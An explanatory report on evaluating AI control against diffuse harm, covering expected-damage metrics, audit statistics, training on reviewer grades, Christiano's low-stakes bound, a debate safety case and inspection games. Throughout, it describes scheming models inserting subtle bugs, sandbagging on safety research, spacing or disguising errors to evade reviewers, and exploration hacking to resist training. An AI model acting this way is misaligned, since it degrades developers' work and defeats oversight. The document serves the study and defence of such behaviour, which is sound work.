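When harm is diffuse, evaluators add up the damage from everything the model does. If the model takes n actions, and action i has a probability pᵢ of causing harm of size hᵢ, then:

Expected damage = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

The safety score is the expected damage with its sign reversed, so a higher score is still better. As before, evaluators use the score for the red team's best strategy. Suppose a model does 10,000 coding tasks and puts a small bug in each. If every bug has a 30% chance of wasting two hours of an engineer's time, the expected damage is 10,000 × 0.3 × 2 = 6,000 hours.

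### When damage adds up

Calculating expected damage doesn't require the actions to be independent. If all the bugs rely on the same weakness in the company's testing, so that either all 10,000 cause harm or none do, the company has a 30% chance of losing 20,000 hours and a 70% chance of losing nothing. The expected damage is still 6,000 hours. That average doesn't show the 30% chance of losing 20,000 hours, which would matter to a company that couldn't survive such a loss.

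Adding up the separate harms gives the total damage only if the size of each harm doesn't depend on the others. If an engineer fixes three bugs with one rewrite of a function, counting the rewrite three times overstates the damage. If a result has three separate safety checks and the model spoils all of them, the sum understates the damage. Spoiling any one check would have done no harm by itself, so the three harms add up to zero. A sum is also wrong when the value of the work is a product, as when one failed component makes the others worthless.

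Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by measuring the harm of each action given all the earlier ones, and assuming that the model behaves well afterwards. The first two spoiled checks then count as harmless, and the third counts as causing the whole loss. Harms measured this way always add up to the total. But a single action may then account for a very large harm, in which case the harm may not be diffuse.

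An average is much easier to estimate than the probability of a rare catastrophe. Hebbar mentions a control project that had only 500 tasks but reported results for deployments of 10,000 by repeatedly sampling from the same scores. With the bugs above, testing 500 tasks would give an estimate of about 5,200 to 6,800 hours of expected damage over 10,000 tasks. If the evaluators had instead looked for a catastrophe and seen none in 500 tasks, they could have ruled out only risks above 0.6% per task. At that rate, at least one catastrophe in 10,000 tasks would be almost certain.

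This shortcut stops working if the developer retrains the model during deployment. As Hebbar points out, training 20 times on the same 500 tasks is not the same as training once on 10,000 different ones.

### Worse than what?

In most tests of concentrated harm, the side task is unrelated to the main task. The red team gains nothing by doing the main tasks badly, so a scheming model would probably do them as well as an honest one until it attacked. With diffuse harm, the attack can consist of doing the main tasks badly. A model that deliberately suggests mediocre experiments may do no damage except by withholding better ones. To measure that damage, evaluators need a baseline for how good the work should have been.

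Suppose again that an honest model would complete 80 out of 100 tasks and the weaker trusted model would complete 40. Under the blue team's safeguards, a scheming model completes 50. The damage from scheming is 30 tasks, the shortfall from the honest model. Comparing the scheming model with the trusted model helps the developer decide whether to use it at all, and here the developer is still ten tasks better off with it.

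Both comparisons treat a bad piece of work as worth nothing, but its value may be negative. If 10 of the 50 completed tasks contain false results, and each of those cancels out the value of two good ones, the total is worth 40 − 20 = 20 tasks. The developer would then have done better with the trusted model, even if nobody found out that the untrusted one was scheming.

Evaluators know the honest baseline because they have run the model in honest mode, but a developer with a possibly scheming model doesn't have that information. Hebbar worries that the blue team in an evaluation usually consists of the researchers who have seen the honest scores, which makes its job unrealistically easy. He suggests using a separate team that hasn't seen them.

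The red team needs a restriction too, or it could provide a less capable model. Hebbar proposes requiring the red team's model to perform as well as the original whenever a password appears in the input. This shows that the model still has the ability when it underperforms without the password.

A developer can also compare a model's performance on similar tasks in different contexts. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise matched tasks without that framing. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model stated that it intended to withhold help. This comparison doesn't require guessing how an honest model would perform, but it would miss a model that underperformed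 equally on everything. Hebbar also cautions that a difference between contexts may be accidental.

### Damage before a conclusive catch

The damage a model can do also depends on how soon the developer responds. Suppose reviewers audit 2% of actions and recognise half of the bad ones they see. Each bad action then has a 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% chance of being caught. If one catch is conclusive and the developer then stops the model, the model commits an average of 1/0.01 = 100 bad actions, including the one caught. Half the time the first catch comes within 69 bad actions, and 95% of the time within 299.

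The model also keeps working while the review is under way. If it takes 1,000 actions a day, 5% of them bad, and a review takes two days, it will commit another 100 bad actions before the developer can respond. In general:

Expected bad actions = 1 / (audit rate × share recognised) + bad actions during the latency

If the model takes a total of 200 bad actions and each does an average of 0.6 hours of harm, as with the bugs above, the expected damage is 120 hours. This is a small one-time loss if the model saves the developer hundreds of hours a day. Either halving the review time or doubling the audit rate to 4% would prevent 50 bad actions on average.

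A scheming model gains little by spacing out its bad actions. If only 0.5% of its actions were bad, it would still commit 100 on average before the first catch, plus another ten during the review, but it would take about ten times as long to reach that point. The developer's loss therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the deployment, provided that the reviewers' misses are independent and that one catch is enough.

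### When honest models make the same mistakes

When bugs look like honest mistakes, finding one is weak evidence that a model is scheming, so reviewers have to count errors. Suppose an honest model makes errors in 5% of its actions, and a scheming model adds deliberate errors that raise its rate to 8%. Suppose also that reviewers recognise every error they see. They then test whether the model's error rate is higher than 5%.

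Suppose the developer wants an honest model to have only a 5% chance of failing the test, and a scheming model to have an 80% chance. Statisticians call this a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. The standard approximation for the number of reviewed actions is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03]² ≈ 383

The square roots reflect how much the error count varies by chance, and 0.03 is the difference in error rate that the reviewers are trying to detect. At a 2% audit rate, they need about 19,000 actions to get 383 reviews. Over those actions, the scheming model makes about 570 more errors than an honest one would.

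If reviewers recognised only half the errors, they would see rates of 2.5% and 4%. They would then need about 790 reviews, and the scheming model would make almost 1,200 extra errors before they finished.

A subtler model can do more damage before it fails the test.

| Scheming model's error rate (honest rate 5%) | Reviews needed | Actions at a 2% audit rate | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
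| 10% | 150 | 7,500 | 375 |
| 8% | 383 | 19,000 | 570 |
| 6% | 3,118 | 156,000 | 1,560 |

The 6% row requires fewer reviews than the 6,800 calculated earlier for the same two rates, because the earlier calculation required a 99% probability of scheming and this test requires less evidence. The subtler model also needs a long deployment to do its damage, since a 6% error rate would produce only 190 extra errors over 19,000 actions. The most damaging error rate therefore depends on the expected length of the deployment.

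After this review, one scheming model in five would still pass and one honest model in twenty would fail. Redwood Research's *Notes on handling non-concentrated failures with AI control* therefore recommends matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A developer might first change the model's instructions, which does little harm if the model is honest. If performance stayed suspiciously low, the developer could investigate further, but would need much stronger evidence to shut the model down.

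Reviewers of real research may do much worse than this calculation assumes. Shenoy and colleagues asked a human researcher to carry out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions. They gave 25 auditors full records of the work, help from AI models and 90 minutes per project. The auditors put the chance of sabotage at 54% or higher in 51% of audits of sabotaged projects and in 31% of audits of honest ones.

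If those flag rates were exact and each audit were independent, a test with the same error rates as above would need about 35 audits to distinguish a model that sabotaged every project from an honest one. But if the model sabotaged only one project in ten, auditors would flag 33% of its projects, compared with 31% for an honest model, and the test would need about 3,300 audits. At 90 minutes each, those audits would take about 5,000 hours.

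With only 22 projects and one saboteur, the flag rates are very imprecise, and the results are also consistent with auditors guessing. Shenoy and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one about 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the humans, but this difference could also be due to chance. They also calculated that if only 1% of projects contained sabotage, only 1.6% of the human auditors' flags would be correct at about the same threshold.

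### Training on what reviewers find

A developer who trains the model on reviewers' grades doesn't have to decide whether it is scheming. In the method Redwood Research describes, reviewers grade a small random sample of actions after the model has taken them. The developer uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes well-graded behaviour more common. The reviews can be slow and cover few actions because diffuse harm builds up slowly enough for training to change the model first. Hebbar adds that the developer doesn't need to know how well an honest model would perform. If the model could get better grades, training should push it to do so.

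Training on imperfect grades can make an honest model worse. Suppose it reduces an honest model's output from 80 tasks to 70, but raises a scheming model's from 50 to 65. If p is the probability that the model is scheming, the expected output is 80 − 30p without training and 70 − 5p with it. Training produces more work on average only if p is above 40%. A developer who cared mainly about the worst case would train even if p were lower, because training raises the scheming model's output.

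Redwood Research suggests a compromise in which the developer occasionally trains the model a little and estimates how much its work would improve with further training. If the improvement would be large, training is worthwhile whatever caused the shortfall, and the shortfall is evidence that something was wrong.

Training might also never correct a scheming model whose grades stay only slightly below an honest model's. Nobody knows how large that gap can be before training corrects it, or how much real damage a model could do within it. If reviewers barely notice subtle flaws in an experiment, a tiny loss in grades could mean a large loss in the value of the work.

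### Christiano's bound on the total loss

Christiano's formal version of low stakes gives a target for how small the total loss from this kind of training should be. The model makes T decisions in sequence. Let yₜ be its output at step t, and y*ₜ the output of an equally capable aligned model. Uₜ(y) is the expected utility if the model outputs y at step t and behaves like the aligned model from then on.

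The stakes, ρ, are the largest difference that any single decision can make to this utility. The latency, k, is the number of steps the developer takes to train on a decision and deploy the updated model. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what the aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor", which Christiano doesn't specify.

His argument starts with the way of adding up harm described earlier. Imagine that the aligned model makes every decision, and then replace its outputs with the actual model's, one at a time. Replacing the first changes the expected utility from U₁(y*₁) to U₁(y₁). Because U₁ assumes aligned behaviour from step 2 onwards, U₁(y₁) is the same quantity as U₂(y*₂), which is where the next replacement starts. The intermediate terms cancel, and the total loss is:

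[U₁(y*₁) − U₁(y₁)] + [U₂(y*₂) − U₂(y₂)] + … + [U_T(y*_T) − U_T(y_T)]

For example, suppose the first of three decisions reduces the expected utility from 100 to 98, the second reduces it to 97, and the third leaves it unchanged. The losses are 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 3. Each loss depends on a single decision, so the developer can train on decisions one by one without predicting their combined effect.

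The next step comes from online learning, the study of systems that make a decision, see how costly it was and then adjust. Regret is the system's total loss minus the loss it would have had with the best fixed settings, chosen in hindsight. If each loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, then gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the settings a small step downhill, satisfies a well-known bound:

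Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

η is the step size, D is the largest possible distance between two settings, and G is the steepest slope of any loss. The first term is large when the steps are small, because the system is slow to leave a bad starting point, and the second is large when the steps are big, because each new loss moves the setting too far. The bound is smallest when η = D/(G√T), which gives a regret of at most DG√T. Since this grows more slowly than T, the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

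*Theoretical predictions on the sample efficiency of training policies and activation monitors* points out that this result holds even if the inputs change during deployment, because the losses can come in any order and don't have to resemble one another. The model may behave badly for a while after a change, but if every decision is low stakes, the bad behavior does little harm before training corrects it.

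For example, suppose the unknown constant and ρ are both 1 and each decision is worth at most one unit. The total value at stake is then at most T, and the bound as a share of that maximum is k/√T.

| Decisions (T) | k = 1,000 | k = 100 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

With a latency of 1,000 decisions, the bound guarantees nothing over a million decisions, because even a model that destroyed everything of value would satisfy it. Over a hundred million decisions, the bound permits a loss of up to 10% of the total value. Making the training loop ten times faster reduces this share as much as making the deployment a hundred times longer.

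Christiano worked through the argument only for k = 1 and expected longer delays to behave similarly. For convex losses, a developer could do better than k√T by rotating the decisions among k separate learners, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each learner would have a regret of about √(T/k), for a total of √(kT). At a million decisions with k = 1,000, that is about 32,000, or 3% of the value at stake, compared with 100% under the k√T bound. Because a different proof can change the result this much, the table is more useful as a guide to what matters than as a forecast of losses.

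A bigger gap in the argument is that neural networks don't have convex losses, so gradient descent might settle on a poor solution, and nobody has proved a comparable bound for them. Christiano answers that such a failure would also hurt an aligned model, so the fair comparison is with the best aligned model that training could find. This answer works only if an aligned model isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one. He thought any good alignment method would have to show this anyway, and said the experiments he knew of broadly fit the theory.

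*Theoretical predictions* uses the convex result as a first guess about how fast training removes bad behaviour, and gives reasons the true speed might be higher or lower. Training could work faster because a scheming model already knows how to do the work properly, so training only has to change whether it does, which may take few examples. It could work more slowly because reviewers will mistake many honest errors for sabotage, and because training makes bad behaviour rarer, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

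Some invented numbers illustrate how much this last problem could slow training. Suppose 10% of actions are bad at first, each bad action has a 1% chance of being caught, and each catch lets training reduce the rate of bad actions by a tenth. Bringing the rate down to 1% would take 22 catches, or about 82,000 actions. The next tenfold reduction would take another 22 catches, but more than 800,000 actions.

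### Low stakes in a safety case

Christiano's argument also assumes that the developer can grade every decision perfectly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explores what a developer could argue without perfect grades. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's safety case, an AI agent does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

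The developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a judge picks the winner. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, throughout the deployment.
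4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim concerns low stakes. Buhl and colleagues accept errors of any kind as long as there are few enough. Because they can't tell where the judge will fail, they assume that every error is as harmful as possible and that the errors may be part of a coordinated plan. If an unacceptable outcome takes at least Z bad actions, the developer has to show that the agent is very unlikely to get that many past the debate in one run.

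Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is ten. The agent makes two errors on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is roughly 1 in 20,000. At an error rate of 0.5%, the average is ten and the chance rises to about 54%.

A scheming model's errors wouldn't be independent, however. Over 100 runs, an error rate of 0.1% allows 200 errors, and the model could make ten of them in a single run, so the developer needs the limit to hold within each run. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre partly to make coordination between runs harder, but they acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

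The agent needs online training because good results before deployment don't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. The new tasks may be different, or the agent may have behaved well only because it was in training. In the sketch, the debaters therefore argue about every answer and action during deployment too, and the developer retrains the models every k steps. Buhl and colleagues also give a version of Christiano's bound that allows for imperfect training:

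Total loss = O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so a longer deployment doesn't reduce its share of the total. With ρ = 1, k = 1,000, ε′ = 1% and the constant again set to 1, the bound falls from 11% of the value at stake after a hundred million decisions to 2% after ten billion, but it never falls below 1%.

Debate might do better than this for some questions. Redwood Research considers a large set of yes-or-no questions in which each correct answer adds the same amount of value. A debater's reward depends only on whether it wins, so a scheming debater that deliberately lost many debates would get much less reward, and training would correct it. If training leaves it close to optimal play, it can change only a small number of answers, however many questions there are. A few wrong answers, say five, would be harmless in a set of 100,000 questions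 but could be a disaster in a set of 20.

If one action is enough to cause an unacceptable outcome, Z is one and almost any error rate is too high. Online training doesn't help, because it corrects the model only after the action. Buhl and colleagues say their sketch doesn't cover such cases, but they hope developers could eventually apply similar training to proposed actions before the model carries any of them out.

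### If the model never tries anything better

Reinforcement learning strengthens good behaviour only if the model sometimes tries it. A scheming model could avoid certain good answers so that training never reinforced them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Christiano's formal definition allows for this problem, because it assumes that the model sometimes explores by acting at random.

Suppose reviewers give the model's usual answer 6 out of 10 and would give its best answer 9, but the model offers the best answer only once in a billion tries. A developer who trained on 100 million decisions would have about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. The model would keep losing three points, a third of what it could have scored, on almost every decision. The loss would grow in proportion to T instead of √T, so its share of the total wouldn't shrink over a longer deployment.

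In the debate safety case, this would undermine the first claim. A debater might never use certain strong counterarguments, and training could appear to have finished even though much better play was possible. The developer would then have no reason to believe the limit ε′ holds, because it applies only to systems that play the game nearly as well as possible. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in this way. The models resisted reinforcement learning in simulated biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones.

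Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to take many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, which would set a minimum standard for the untrusted model. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back good arguments. They say these are early ideas and that they don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee.

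## When the two measures rank the same deployment differently

The probability of catastrophe is an expected value. If an evaluator gives a 1 to every episode that ends in catastrophe and a 0 to every other episode, the expected score is the probability of catastrophe. Expected damage is an expected value too, so it might seem that the evaluator could combine the two measures by adding catastrophe to the sum as one more harm.

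The mathematics is correct, and engineers who design automatic controllers rely on it. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses a variable that starts at 1. Each step multiplies it by 1 if the system is still safe and by 0 if it isn't. The variable therefore ends at 1 if every step was safe and at 0 otherwise, so its expected final value is the probability of a safe run.

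A variable that records whether a catastrophe has occurred can't change after the first one. If the catastrophe is the theft of the model's weights, a second theft adds little harm. But a running total of damage can keep growing, because the five-hundredth bug may cost a company as much as the first.

A conclusive catch also ends the episode, and a low probability of catastrophe can depend heavily on that rule. Suppose reviewers catch each attempt with probability 0.3, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.003. If the developer stops the model after one catch, a model that keeps attacking succeeds about 1% of the time. If the developer stops it only after n catches, the probability of success is 1 − (0.3/0.303)ⁿ, which is about 5% for five catches and 26% for thirty. With diffuse harm, finding one innocent-looking bug usually doesn't end the episode, so the damage from later bugs still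 counts.

The probability also takes far more episodes to estimate than the average ordinary damage does. If the probability is 0.1%, evaluators need about 100,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the probability. They need only 25 episodes to estimate average ordinary damage with the same relative precision if its standard deviation is half its average.

### Two plans in opposite order

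Suppose a developer can use its reviewers in two ways. Under plan A, they mostly check outputs that the monitor flags as suspicious. Under plan B, they mostly grade random samples of ordinary work, and the developer trains the model on the grades. Plan A has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and 50 units of expected ordinary damage. Plan B has a 1% chance of catastrophe and 5 units of expected ordinary damage.

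Plan A is better on the concentrated measure, 99.9% to 99%, and plan B is better on the diffuse one, −5 to −50. To choose between them on expected loss, the developer needs a cost for the catastrophe, K, in the same units as the damage. Plan B has the lower expected loss if:

5 + 0.01K < 50 + 0.001K

This is true only if K is below 5,000.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Expected loss, plan A | Expected loss, plan B |
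|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 55 | 55 |
| 20,000 | 70 | 205 |

If the developer is unsure how much harm a catastrophe would do, the ranking depends on the average harm it expects. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the harm would be 1,000 units and a 10% chance that it would be a million. The average is 100,900, so plan A is much better, even though plan B would be better in the more likely case. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the worst possibilities, which are usually the hardest to estimate.

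### A price on catastrophe, or a limit on its probability

The expected losses in the table combine the measures into a single loss, with K as the weight. A developer could instead cap the probability of catastrophe and choose the plan with the least ordinary damage among those that meet the cap. It would choose plan A with a cap of 0.5%, whatever the value of K, and plan B with a cap of 2%.

A weighted loss needs a weight for catastrophe, but evaluators can use it to rank two plans without knowing the full risk of either. Suppose the red team missed an attack that adds five percentage points to the risk of both plans, raising them from 0.1% and 1% to 5.1% and 6%. The difference is still 0.9 points, so the break-even weight stays at 5,000. But neither plan meets a cap of 0.5% or even 2%. A cap requires a good estimate of the absolute risk, which is much harder to get because nobody can be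 sure that the red team found the best attack.

The red team also needs to know the weight. A strategy that maximises the chance of catastrophe may do little ordinary damage, because the model behaves well while it waits for an opportunity. Suppose the strategy that gives plan A its 0.1% chance of catastrophe does only 2 units of ordinary damage, and the strategy that does 50 units never attempts a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as 5,000 units of damage, the two strategies cause expected losses of 7 and 50. Adding the worst result on each measure gives 55, which is more than either strategy causes. Evaluators who want to use a weighted loss should have the red team maximise that loss directly.

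A cap on the probability of catastrophe doesn't require a number for how bad a catastrophe would be, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes and how likely they may be. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind as leaving the exact threshold for severe harm unspecified. DeepMind excludes harms that happen regularly, such as a self-driving car crash, includes the permanent destruction of humanity, and leaves the cases in between to society. An evaluator can't calculate a probability of catastrophe until someone has settled those cases.

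A strict cap also accepts a risk of 0.49% and rejects one of 0.51%, though no evaluation could reliably distinguish them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that thresholds may give developers an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. It recommends that thresholds inform decisions without being the sole basis for them, and argues that regulators have the most legitimacy to define the thresholds.

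Engineers often turn a cap into a weighted loss because the resulting problem is easier to solve. *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods* (2022) adds the probability of failure, times a fixed weight, to the original objective. It shows that tuning the weight can reach a desired level of safety, but leaves the exact relation between the weight and the permitted risk to future work. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) uses a similar conversion, but assumes that at least one policy has a risk strictly below the cap. If the cap were 0.05%, neither of our plans would have a risk below it, whatever the weight.

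Even when some plan meets the cap, there may be no weight that selects the best one. The paper on *Vulcan* (2018), an algorithm for planning under limits on risk, gives a small example. We can make another by adding a plan C, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and 35 units of damage. Under a cap of 0.5%, plan C is the best choice, because plan A does more damage and plan B is too risky. But no weight on the probability of catastrophe gives plan C the lowest weighted loss, because it beats plan A only if the weight is below 3,750 and beats plan B only if the weight is above 6,000.

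A developer could get the same 0.5% average risk by choosing plan A with probability 5/9 and plan B with probability 4/9. Expected damage would be 30 units, five fewer than under plan C. But whenever the draw selected plan B, the developer would knowingly run a deployment with twice the permitted risk.

If nobody can agree on a weight, evaluators can try several and show decision-makers the results. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) uses four weights to trace a Pareto frontier, the set of options where one score can rise only if the other falls. One of its controllers scored −1,367 on the ordinary objective, where higher is better, compared with −3,509 for a controller that only maximised the probability of success. Varying the weight would still miss plan C, even though it is on the frontier of our three plans, so evaluators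 should also list the available plans.

Developers could also keep concentrated and diffuse harm separate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits harm into reversible and irreversible parts, and includes a result that neither review nor the ability to undo damage can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. A developer using this approach might insist on blocking catastrophic actions in advance but accept later review for ordinary bugs.

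### A hundred deployments

Most developers run a model more than once. If each deployment has an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 deployments is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, while the average damage per deployment stays the same.

| Number of deployments | Catastrophe under plan A | Catastrophe under plan B | Ordinary damage per deployment, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
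| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 50 and 5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 50 and 5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% | 50 and 5 |

A cap on each deployment's risk can therefore permit a high total risk. A cap of 0.5% allows a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 deployments. To keep the total below 1%, the developer would have to cap each deployment's risk at about 0.01%. Evaluators testing this directly would need about 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe to support a claim that a deployment meets that cap.

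The break-even level of damage from a catastrophe also changes with scale if the catastrophe can happen only once. Suppose the catastrophe is again the theft of the weights, and ordinary damage continues afterwards. Over 100 deployments, plan B prevents 4,500 units of ordinary damage and raises the chance of a theft by about 54 percentage points. Its expected loss is lower if the theft does less than about 8,350 units of damage, up from 5,000 for one deployment. The break-even level rises because repeated thefts add no further damage. If every catastrophe did new damage, it would stay at 5,000.

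These totals assume that the deployments fail independently. If all 100 share one weakness and would fail together, there is a 1% chance of 100 catastrophes at once and a 99% chance of none. The expected number of catastrophes is one with or without independence, so it can't be used to tell a likely single catastrophe from a small chance of 100.

Averaging unequal risks understates the total risk. The aggregate risk that Jones and colleagues forecast is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i gets a harmful answer. The same formula works for independent deployments. If 99 deployments each have a 0.01% risk and one has a 50% risk, the total risk is just over 50%. Giving all 100 the average risk, about 0.51%, would give a total of only 40%. An evaluator who reports the average would also hide the one deployment that the developer most needs to fix.

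### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Christiano wrote in *low stakes alignment* that he knew how to define the low-stakes part of the alignment problem but not quite how to formulate catastrophes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) gives one possible formulation, defining a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error as well as a global disaster.

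In the model, a learner makes T decisions in sequence. At each step it sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Because each payoff is conditional on there being no earlier catastrophe, the product equals this overall chance even if the risks at different steps aren't independent.

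The learner never sees the payoffs, since in real life people observe whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Plaut and his co-authors measure its regret against the mentor:

Regret = log(mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − log(learner's chance)

If the mentor has a 99% chance and the learner has a 90% chance, the regret is log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095.

Christiano's bound, like most results in online learning, only guarantees that the average regret per step tends to zero as T grows. That isn't enough for catastrophes. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner has the same small risk at every step.

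| Learner's risk per step | Catastrophe, T = 100 | Catastrophe, T = 10,000 | Catastrophe, T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | Over 99.99% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1/T | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1/(T√T) | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |

The average regret tends to zero in every row. With a risk of 1/√T per decision and T = 10,000 decisions, each decision is 99% safe, but the chance of surviving them all is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Plaut and his co-authors therefore require the total regret to tend to zero.

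They also want the learner to become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks for help tends to zero. Their first theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee both goals in general. In the worst case, a learner that asks for help this rarely is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one.

The proof divides the possible inputs, numbers from 0 to 1, into many small sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky action, and asking about one section provides no information about the others. For example, with 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the sections get no question, so the learner has to guess there. In one version of the construction, a wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average chance is 1 in 40,000. If half the guesses are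 wrong, the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. A learner with more questions could ask about all these sections, but the worst case would then have more sections.

A positive result is possible with added assumptions. The learner can query a mentor, who should be almost always safe, since matching a dangerous mentor would be worthless. The learner can also transfer advice between similar inputs, an assumption called local generalization. If a doctor says it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot. Formally, using the mentor's action for one input on another can reduce performance by at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L.

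The mentor's policy must also be learnable. It is enough for the policy to belong to a class with finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best possible learner. Finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on how many patterns of answers the class can produce, is also enough, provided the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. Ordinary online learning works under these same conditions.

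Under these assumptions, a simple algorithm can follow a standard learning method on familiar inputs and ask for help on unfamiliar ones. Its total regret and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero, but possibly very slowly. In an earlier version of the paper, the bound on the number of requests for help grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants and other factors, a million decisions would allow 100,000 requests with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. Code or research would probably need many more dimensions, so the guarantee mainly shows what is possible in principle.

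*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards to the problem. In its example, one action leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Many earlier analyses compare the learner with a better policy only in the situations that the learner reaches. Under that comparison, a learner in Hell has no further regret, because all actions there are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows its own path. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, a learner with a 1% chance of entering Hell at the start has an expected regret of 0.01 per step, however long it runs.

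With this comparison, an average that tends to zero does rule out a lasting chance of early catastrophe, because an early catastrophe loses all the reward that would have followed. The paper gives an algorithm that achieves this, again with a mentor and local generalization. The comparison is a natural way to set the weight on a catastrophe in a weighted loss, but it would give almost no weight to one on the last day of a deployment. A developer would have to add any harm that continued after the deployment ended to the loss.

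The learner in both papers tries to avoid catastrophe and lacks only knowledge, while the "adversary" in the mathematics chooses the situations the learner faces. A scheming model, by contrast, might know which action was catastrophic and wouldn't ask a mentor before taking it. A developer could instead treat its monitor as the learner, human reviewers as the mentor and the scheming model as the source of inputs. Local generalization would then be hard to defend, because changing one character can turn harmless code into a backdoor.

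## The red team and the blue team as players in a formal game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and somebody who may want to break the rules. It suits AI control better than online learning models do, because the opponent knows which acts are forbidden and times them to avoid the inspector. Game theorists began studying these games in the 1960s for arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analysed an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. A blue team that can review only 20 solutions out of 1,000 has much the same problem.

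*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of inspection games in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. It treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done.

### Two periods and one inspection

The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and at most one violation. The violator gets +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a caught one and 0 for complying. The inspector's payoffs are the same with the signs reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, and the violator can see whether the inspector came in period 1 before deciding what to do in period 2.

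Period 2 is then easy to work out. If the inspector has already used its inspection, the violator can break the rules safely and get +1. If the inspector has saved it, the inspector will certainly come, so the violator complies and gets 0. The rest of the game depends on what the two players do in period 1. The violator's payoffs are:

| | Violate in period 1 | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect in period 1** | −1 | +1 |
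| **Save the inspection** | +1 | 0 |

If the inspector always inspects in period 1, the violator waits and gets 1. If the inspector always saves the inspection, the violator acts at once and also gets 1. A predictable inspector therefore does no better than one who never inspects.

Suppose instead that the inspector comes in period 1 with probability p. The violator's expected payoff is then −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p from violating at once and p from waiting, and the violator will choose whichever is larger. The inspector minimizes the larger payoff by making the two equal, which gives p = 1/3 and a payoff of 1/3 to the violator.

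| Chance of inspecting in period 1 | Violating at once pays | Waiting pays | Violator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
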